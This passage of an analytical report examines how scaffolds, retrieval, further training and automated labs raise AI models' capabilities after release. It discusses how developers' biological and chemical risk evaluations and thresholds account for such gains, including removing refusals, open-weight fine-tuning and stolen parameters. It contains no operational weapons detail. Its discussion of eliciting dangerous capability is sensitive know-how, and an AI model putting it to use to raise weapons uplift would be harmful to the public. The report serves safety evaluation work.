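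All of these scaffolds let the model read files, edit them and run commands. These abilities probably provide most of the benefit, because a model that couldn't open the program could fix very few of its faults. Comparisons between scaffolds don't measure this benefit.

### Whether models trained as agents gain less

On routine repairs, newer models seem to gain less from an elaborate scaffold. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for mini-SWE-agent and a more complex scaffold, OpenHands. OpenHands added 13.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 5.5 for the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. It also closed a smaller share of the remaining gap to a perfect score for the newer model, 16% compared with 29%, so the smaller gap doesn't explain the drop.

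Hu and colleagues found a similar trend in their own tests of Qwen models on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repairs. The advantage of a complex scaffold shrank from about 6 points for the weakest model to 2.7 for the strongest. The pattern was less regular among DeepSeek models, where the middle of the range gained most and the strongest model gained almost nothing.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent open-weight models on a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro. Changing the scaffold changed GLM-5.3's score by 0.9 points and Kimi K3's by 1.7. The score of Inkling, the weakest of the three, changed by 7.5 points. The two stronger models scored at least 95% with every scaffold, so they had little room to improve. However, Kimi K3 used half as many tokens per solved task with one scaffold as with another.

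The gains are different on harder or less familiar work. In ProgramBench, an agent has to write a whole program that behaves like an existing one. Hu and colleagues found that only the strongest models consistently benefited from a complex scaffold on this benchmark. They built a scaffold, NanoHarness, which raised Qwen3.7-Max from 42.9% to 50.3%. Specialised helper agents added 5.9 points when tested separately, and tools for reading and editing files added 4.6. Condensing the history, which had helped a lot in the puzzle games, lowered the score by 4.9 points, probably because it removed details the model needed later.

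*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested models on general research tasks that require browsing the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, changing the scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.7's score by up to 28 points, more than it moved the scores of weaker Claude models. Starace had predicted the opposite before collecting data, expecting stronger models to depend less on their scaffold. The 28-point figure excludes runs that failed because of a technical fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs are counted as wrong. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning, and the simplest scaffold had different web tools from the other two.

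A scaffold can still help a recent model repair code if it addresses a particular weakness. In *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026), a scaffold that made MiniMax-M3 reason through the code at each stage of a repair raised its success rate from 53% to 68% on part of SWE-bench Pro. The largest single improvement came from having the model work out expected results before writing tests.

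Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained newer models specifically on repair tasks, which would leave less for a scaffold to add. Hsu and colleagues argue that models have had few biology problems with checkable answers to train on. If both are right, biology may resemble the less familiar software tasks, and a good scaffold could add more to computer-based biology than to routine code repair.

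### Software and biology side by side

Fewer studies isolate the effects of retrieval and further training on software tasks. The closest counterpart to giving a biology model a search tool is giving a coding agent written background on the project. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested this with two agents on 17 tasks and found no measurable change in their success rate. With so few tasks, the study could have missed a difference of 10 percentage points or more. The agents failed mostly because they implemented changes badly, and rarely because they lacked knowledge of the project. Biology models likewise gained little from search when they had to find the fault in an experiment.

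Training has helped more with code in at least one case. In *ExecCritic* (2026), further training on repairs raised the share of SWE-bench Verified faults that a small Qwen model fixed from 61.2% to 68.3%. But extra cybersecurity training gave gpt-oss a gain within the margin of error.

Some biology is also agentic software work. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 146 problems in analysing measurements of which genes are active in different parts of a tissue. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% with a basic scaffold, 48.1% with Claude Code and 61.7% with a scaffold from LatchBio. The researchers work for LatchBio, so the tasks may suit its product. Longer analyses remain very difficult. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026), the best combinations of model and scaffold succeeded in 8 of 72 runs.

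The table compares these results with earlier ones from biology and chemistry. The scores are percentages of each test's maximum.

| Addition | Task and model | Starting score | Gain in points | Share of headroom closed | Source |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Retrieval | Biology: fault-finding in written procedures (deep research) | 27 | 1 | 1% | OpenAI |
| Retrieval | Biology: questions answered only in full papers (GPT-5.4) | 17.6 | 61.3 | 74% | *EMBL AI Librarian* |
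| Retrieval workflow | Security: recognising one attack (four smaller models) | 0 | 93 | 93% | Eilertsen and colleagues |
| Better memory | Puzzle games (GPT-6 Astra) | 62.7 | 35.9 | 96% | ARC Prize |
| Richer scaffold | Software: repairs (MiniMax-M3) | 53 | 15 | 32% | *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* |
| Richer scaffold | Software: writing whole programs (Qwen3.7-Max) | 42.9 | 7.4 | 13% | Hu and colleagues |
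| Richer scaffold | Biology: data analysis (Claude Opus 4.5) | 38.4 | 23.3 | 38% | Workman and colleagues |
| Scaffold and 75 tools | Chemistry: design and calculation (GLM-5.3) | 23.9 | 30.6 | 40% | Liu, Li and colleagues |
| Further training | Software: repairs (small Qwen model) | 61.2 | 7.1 | 18% | *ExecCritic* |

The ratio between software and biology gains depends heavily on which tasks are compared. The 15-point gain on software repairs is 15 times the gain from browsing on biology fault-finding. But the 61-point gain on biology questions about full papers is eight times the gain from a richer scaffold on whole programs, which would mean biology benefits more.

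The starting points also differ, because each coding agent in the table could already run commands before the researchers added anything, while the models that answered the biology questions began with no tools. The models differ in strength, and a point means different things on different tests. The ARC-AGI-3 score, for example, depends on how few moves a player needs compared with people, while the score in the repair tests is the share of faults fixed.

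The kind of task seems to matter more than the field. Gains were large when the addition supplied something the model needed, such as a document, a memory of earlier moves or a reliable calculation, and small when the model had to diagnose a failed experiment. On the one biology task that resembles programming, a better scaffold achieved a larger share of the possible improvement than in either software example.

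The table has no row for laboratory work because the bench trials didn't measure what tools add to a model. There is therefore still no direct comparison between software and the physical part of the claim about weapons.

A meaningful ratio would require testing the same model with the same additions in both fields. Researchers could choose software and biology tasks that take experts about two hours each and that the model completes about 40% of the time with a basic loop. They could then add search, better memory and a checking step one at a time. Even then, the ratio would apply only to that model and those tasks.

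### Whether cheap feedback explains the gains

The argument's fourth premise is that scaffolds help with software because a model can act, see the result and retry easily. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested part of this by stopping coding agents from running the program they were repairing, while still letting them read and edit its files. On 200 repair tasks, Claude Code succeeded 64% of the time when it could run the program freely and 63% when it could not. Across Claude Code and Codex, the average difference was 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

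The tests the agents ran themselves often missed mistakes. Between 81% and 100% of the commercial agents' failed repairs had passed them. The agents also finished 54–66% of the tasks with a single edit, so they had little use for retries.

These repairs were fairly short, and some of the fixes may have been in the models' training data. Lin and colleagues repeated the test with an older open-weight model that was less likely to have been trained on them, and it solved 10% of the tasks under both conditions. But a model that weak may be unable to use good feedback. The result is evidence against the premise for short repairs, but it doesn't show whether the premise holds for longer projects.

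Poor feedback can make a model's work worse. In *ExecCritic*, the trained Qwen model fixed 68.3% of faults without test feedback. The paper's reported differences between conditions imply that tests from an untrained model lowered this score to 64.6%. Tests from a second model trained to write them raised it to 72.6%, and the benchmark's own hidden tests raised it to 77.6%. The model could revise its work with all three kinds of feedback, so the differences between them came from the quality of the tests.

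Retries also help less when a model repeats its mistakes. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) reports that taking the best of three attempts raised Claude's success rate on repairs from 65% to 74%. If every attempt had an independent 65% chance of success, the best of three would have succeeded about 96% of the time. Choosing the best attempt also requires a reliable check.

Scaffolds can help by guiding how a model uses feedback it can already get. In ProgramBench, an agent can run the original program as often as its time allows to see how it behaves. Hu and colleagues describe one task in which Qwen3.7-Max ran the original 133 times with the basic scaffold and passed 25% of the tests. With NanoHarness, it ran the original only 43 times and passed 68%. On another task, NanoHarness increased the number of runs from 3 to 45, and the share of tests passed rose from 62% to 75%. Hu and colleagues chose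 these cases as illustrations, but in both of them the feedback was equally easy to get with either scaffold.

Retrying a software task does take little time and effort, but it is less certain than the premise suggests that this explains what scaffolds add. Easy feedback may matter more during training, when developers can give a model huge numbers of programming tasks that a computer marks automatically. Most of the benefit would then be a higher software score before release, which would leave less to gain afterwards.

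### Whether automated laboratories would give biology the same advantage

Cloud labs, where robots carry out a customer's instructions, could run an agent's experiments and return the measurements, which the agent could use to plan the next experiment. Davidson and colleagues cite connecting a model to robotic chemistry equipment as an example of an addition that could increase ability in a narrow but dangerous field.

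But an automated laboratory would still have to wait for living things to grow. If each round of a harmless yeast experiment takes two days, an agent could complete 28 rounds in eight weeks. A coding agent whose tests take five minutes could complete 28 rounds in under two and a half hours. Robots can make up for some of this delay by testing many samples at once. With 96 samples in each round, the agent would have results from 2,688 samples after eight weeks.

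Testing many samples at once helps with choosing among known alternatives, such as different temperatures or amounts of sugar, but it helps less with finding out why an experiment failed, because the result of one test often determines what to test next.

The results are also harder to interpret than a software error. If the yeast dies, the cause could be contamination, a faulty heater or an old ingredient, and no error message shows which one. Measurements vary between identical samples, so the agent has to repeat them. The experiment with poor software tests suggests that an agent could end up with a worse plan than it started with if it trusts a misleading measurement.

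Automation would therefore probably help biology most with improving a design that already works and least with diagnosing failures. Access would also differ, because someone can run a coding agent privately on their own computer, while a customer of a commercial laboratory has to send each experiment to a company that can examine the order and refuse it.

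## How far release evaluations allow for later gains

When a developer decides whether to release a model, most of the tools that people will use with it don't exist yet. Tests before release can include the search tools and scaffolds available at the time, but the decision also depends on how much the developer expects later additions to help.

### From test results to a release decision

OpenAI and Anthropic define their thresholds in words, by what help a model could give and to whom. OpenAI's High threshold, which it applied to gpt-oss, is about helping novices with known biological threats. A model reaches the first of Anthropic's two thresholds, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team working on a new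 weapon could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the project would otherwise need.

No single test measures either ability, so Anthropic runs several and decides in advance which scores it will consider notable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists three tests related to CB-1. (Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted users get Mythos.)

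| Test | Notable result | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, two tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that passes order screening | All 10 targets | 1 of 10 |

Staff specialists write up the evidence, and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgement without applying a formula to these scores. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 may have CB-1 capabilities and treats it as though it does.

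Anthropic can still release a model that crosses CB-1, but it adds protections, including classifiers that check requests and answers in real time, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security against theft of the model. When it is unclear whether a model has crossed the threshold, treating it as if it has works like a very large safety margin. A better search tool can't change that decision, though it could still make the protections inadequate.

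Later gains matter more for CB-2, which Anthropic says its models have not crossed.

| Model | Date of verdict | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed |

In June, Anthropic called the CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5 "much less clear and obvious" than earlier ones. It thought the model could probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons, and might already replace world-class experts in a few areas. Anthropic therefore gave Fable 5 new classifiers that restrict advanced biology research, although the model was officially below the threshold.

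### What the evaluations already included

The experts who tested Mythos 5.1 in September generally had web search, research tools and an earlier version of the model without safeguards. Anthropic also paired biologists with experienced language model users, because a good biologist may be poor at prompting.

Teams of two had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. With Mythos 5, two of the three teams of general biologists outscored all three teams that had a plant-disease specialist. Anthropic called this its strongest single sign of CB-2 capability. With Mythos 5.1, the teams with specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Every team had the model, so neither exercise measured how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

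| Addition | What the September evaluations included | What could still change |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal removal | An earlier version without safeguards | The final version may be more capable |
| Retrieval | Web search and research tools in expert sessions | Better search tools and newer papers |
| Scaffold | Code, a graphics processor and up to 24 hours in design tests | Larger budgets and new scaffolds |
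| Domain fine-tuning | No specialist version | Training in biology or chemistry |
| Skilled users | Biologists paired with experienced model users | Techniques that people discover later |

Tests of the version without safeguards may have understated the model's abilities. Anthropic suspects that this version showed some faults, such as overconfident estimates, more than the final version does.

The time and computing budget may also have been too small. In one test, the model had two hours and a million tokens to predict how RNA sequences would perform in an unnamed experiment and then design better ones. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, measured by cost, and suggests showing how the score changes as the budget grows.

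Anthropic also ran a longer version of the test, which gave the model 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded attempts by an older model to learn from. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, so the shorter test had understated what it could do. Because time, tokens and examples all changed together, it's unclear which of them helped.

Scaffolds seem less likely to push Mythos 5.1 over the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic found that better harnesses and prompts partly corrected the model's weaknesses, but that it remained poor at producing new ideas despite persistent effort. That finding depends on few people, and the three chemistry experts disagreed. Two rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while the third gave it zero out of four. The *Review* agrees with the CB-2 verdict but objects that Anthropic disclosed no outside check of the chemical and biological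 evidence, although it had disclosed such checks for other risks.

### Adding a safety margin

A developer can allow for later gains explicitly by adding a safety margin to the test result. It should act when:

measured score + expected later gain ≥ threshold

The developer could act by adding safeguards, limiting access or delaying the release. The margin for later gains should cover only additions that were missing from the tests. If the model already had web search when it was tested, for example, the margin should include later improvements in search but not the whole benefit of searching.

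Suppose a developer sets a threshold of 70 out of 100 on a biology test. Its new model scores 58 with search and without refusals. The developer expects later scaffolds to add five points and specialist training to add three. The total of 66 is below the threshold, so the developer releases the model without further safeguards.

The decision can change if the developer is less sure of the gain, even when its best estimate stays at eight points.

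| Belief about the gain | Average final score | Highest final score | Chance of reaching 70 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Somewhere from 6 to 10 points, centred on 8 | 66 | 68 | 0% |
| 2, 4 or 18 points, each equally likely | 66 | 76 | 33% |

Whether a 33% chance that a model will reach the threshold is acceptable depends on the possible loss and the cost of safeguards. If p is the chance that the model gets there, L is the expected loss from releasing a model above the threshold without safeguards, and C is the cost of the safeguards, the developer should add them when p × L is greater than C, assuming they would prevent the loss. For example, if L is ten times C, the developer should add safeguards whenever p is above 10%, so a 33% chance would justify them.

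A simpler method is to add a high estimate of the gain instead of the average. In this example, it leads to the same decisions.

The measured score is uncertain too. On a test with about 100 questions, the margin of error can be eight points or more, which is as large as the whole expected gain in the example. The score also depends on how many attempts are counted. On one agentic biosecurity task, Reflection AI found that Beam averaged 27.9% overall but 51.6% when only the best of three attempts counted. A user who can recognise the best attempt gets close to the higher figure.

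The expected gain is the hardest part to estimate. Browsing added one to four points on OpenAI's biology tests, while a literature tool added 61 points on questions about full papers. A developer therefore has to use a gain measured on the same kind of task, and the newest additions may not have been measured. No one knows which test score corresponds to meaningful help for a novice, either. Publishing the margin allowed for later gains would still be useful, because outsiders could compare the developer's assumptions with what happened later.

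### How a verdict can expire

Better search can make an earlier evaluation's conclusion wrong even if the model hasn't changed. Mythos 5.1's training data ends in June 2026, so it depends on search for anything published since. A new scaffold can have a similar effect if it corrects a weakness that helped keep the model below the threshold.

A model's uplift can also rise while its test scores stay the same, if people learn and share better ways to question it. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. Even Anthropic's science-trained staff had to draw on their subject knowledge to ask useful questions.

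An evaluation's conclusion may also hold for one group of people and not another. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, gave limited uplift to people who otherwise couldn't develop these weapons, but was less certain about people who already had some of the expertise.

Outsiders can also train an open-weight model further. Suppose the developer in the example publishes its model. Better search adds two points in the first six months, and a new scaffold adds five by the end of the year, bringing its score to 65. A biology company then trains the model for its own research, which adds six more points, and publishes the result. The new version scores 71, although none of the three changes would have crossed the threshold alone.

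### Retesting and restricting a released model

The developer of a closed model can repeat its tests when a new tool appears and then change what users can do. Anthropic's regular risk reports cover all its models, so it can use them to revise earlier assessments.

A developer can also tighten the safeguards without retraining the model. When Fable 5's classifiers detected a restricted request, Anthropic's apps sent it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user. Anthropic blocked such requests by default when they came from customers' own software.

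A developer can even withdraw a closed model. *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*, an archive page from the software company Bike4Mind, records that access to both models stopped on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive. The reason was legal, but a developer could stop access in the same way in response to a new test result.

This control lasts only while the developer keeps the parameters secret, because a stolen model is as hard to recall as an openly released one. Anthropic thought that a highly capable state making a determined attempt would have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the parameters.

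Anyone can retest an open-weight model, so outsiders can more easily discover that the conclusion of its release evaluation no longer holds. The developer can do little in response beyond warning people and no longer running the model on its own servers, because the copies that others have downloaded will keep working.

Closed and open releases therefore need different margins. A closed model's margin has to cover the gains people might find before the developer next tests the model and can respond, while an open model's has to cover everything people might add, including specialist training, for as long as the model remains useful. OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss measured part of that gain, but not the gain from the extensive training for ordinary biology that METR described. An eight-point margin that is enough for six months of closed access could be far too small for an open release.

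### Beam and the comparison with existing models

Reflection AI assessed Beam mainly by its marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to what people can already do with existing ones. It rated Beam's biological and chemical risk as "Limited", meaning that the model does not materially help attackers or widen the range of threats compared with similar open-weight models.

This is why its 20-person trial compared Beam, then unreleased, with Kimi K3 rather than with the internet. Participants didn't know which model they had. An expert graded each plan on 14 weighted items, which made up 80% of the score. The rest depended on how far the plan got through the necessary stages. One Beam user and two Kimi users scored above zero. Without the higher-scoring Kimi user, the Kimi group's average would have been about 1.1 instead of 6.6.

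A trial this small can rule out a large effect that most people would share. If half of all such novices could score above zero with Beam, the chance that at most one in a group of ten would do so is only about 1%. But if one novice in 20 could write a dangerous plan, which would be alarming for a model with millions of users, the chance that a group of ten would include no such person is about 60%.

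The trial was even weaker as a comparison. If no one in one group had scored above zero, at least five of the ten people in the other would have had to do so for the difference in numbers to be statistically significant.

Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The results are consistent with that, though the trial had no internet-only group. The company describes no biological test of a version with refusals removed or specialist training added, so its results give little indication of how much the models could gain after release. Reflection AI treats the trial as one piece of evidence among several and is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

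As Wallace and colleagues warned, comparing new models only with existing ones can hide a gradual rise in absolute risk. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, all 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison scored between 48.3% and 61%, and four were within one percentage point of Beam's top score. Beam's score was therefore unremarkable compared with the other models' scores, even though all 13 models beat the experts at answering questions about work with dangerous pathogens.

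Suppose developers agree that a new open model adds no material risk if it scores no more than two points above the best existing one. Ten successive releases, each two points above the last, would then raise the best open model's score by 20 points without any developer breaking the rule.

The marginal approach has a sound basis, because keeping a new model private prevents little harm if an equally capable one is already free to download. But two models with similar scores may not gain equally from further training, so a fair comparison would give both the same tools and training. Developers could also compare each release with a fixed baseline, such as the internet alone or the best open model on a given date. This would show the total increase even if each step was small.

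### Precaution when the tests are weak

In June 2025, Epoch AI examined eight developers' biological evaluations and found no strong evidence in them that models could enable amateurs to make weapons. Question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI argued that a low score on a question set is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a high score is hard to interpret. But a low score is much less reassuring if evaluators tested the model without tools that users will have.

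Epoch AI also found that many other evaluations gave too little detail to judge. Some secrecy protects dangerous information, but developers often left out harmless facts, such as how they elicited the model's best performance and whether they thought the effort was sufficient. Outsiders need those facts to estimate how much the model's performance could still improve. Epoch AI found no published biological evaluations for four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek).

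Its other main criticism was that the tests hardly covered physical obstacles such as manual skill and access to a laboratory. Active Site's trial has since tested novices' practical skills, but it supplied the laboratory, so it did not test whether they could get access to one.

Despite this, Epoch AI thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Anthropic had found that it could no longer rule out the model helping someone make a weapon, though it had not shown that the model would. Anthropic describes such an attack as unlikely but potentially severe enough to guard against. Its only laboratory evidence at the time was a 2024 pilot with eight people, which found no uplift, partly because even participants with only the internet did surprisingly well.

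Defences also take time to build, which favours acting early. RAND (2026) proposes nine kinds of protection against biological attacks that use AI, including safeguards for open models and controlled access to sensitive ones. Some would take years to build and test, so a government or company that waited for undeniable evidence would be unprotected while they were being developed.

Precaution hinders some legitimate work. Anthropic made Fable 5's classifiers broad so that it could launch the model sooner, and planned to make them more precise afterwards. Until then, some biologists with harmless questions would have received answers from a weaker model.

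It is also hard to know when a developer could safely relax restrictions it adopted because it couldn't rule out serious uplift. Active Site's trial had 153 participants and still couldn't exclude a doubling of novices' success rate. Before the next trial, a developer could decide how large an uplift would matter, then test the model with the best available tools in a study large enough to detect that uplift. If the measured uplift plus a margin for later gains fell below that threshold, the developer would have a reason to loosen the restrictions.
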